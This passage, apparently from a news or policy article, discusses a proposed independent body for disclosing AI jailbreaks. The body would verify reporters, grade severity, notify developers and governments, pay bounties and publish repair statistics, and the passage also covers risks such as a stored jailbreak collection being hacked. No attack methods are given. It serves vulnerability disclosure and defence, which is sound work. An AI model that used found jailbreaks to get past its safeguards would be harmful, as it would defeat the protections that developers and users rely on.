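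Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an organisation that would settle disputes and also accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked. It would grade the reports on a common scale with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and give the developers a limited time to fix the problem. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from money the developers had contributed, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long each took to fix.

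Under this arrangement, the developer would no longer set the grade or the publication date, and a tester who found a jailbreak that works on five models would have to report it only once. The figures would also show how long repairs normally take.

The plan has weaknesses too. A collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be a very attractive target for hackers, so the organisation would need to delete full prompts as soon as possible. Developers that pay for the bounties could also threaten to leave if the grades were too harsh. Charging them a fixed annual fee regardless of their grades would help, especially if the law required them to pay it. The organisation also couldn't fix the flaws itself.

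Parts of such a system exist. The FLARE-AI form can send a report to the CERT Coordination Center. In July 2026 the White House launched a federal clearing house for vulnerabilities, which Moussouris describes as covering open-source software and critical infrastructure. The clearing house isn't designed for jailbreaks, although Anthropic has separately promised to tell the government about significant ones. A government body could require answers from developers more easily than a nonprofit could. But it might want to keep some jailbreaks for its own use, or respond to a minor one by ordering a model offline. A developer that feared either would have a new reason to give its findings low severity grades.
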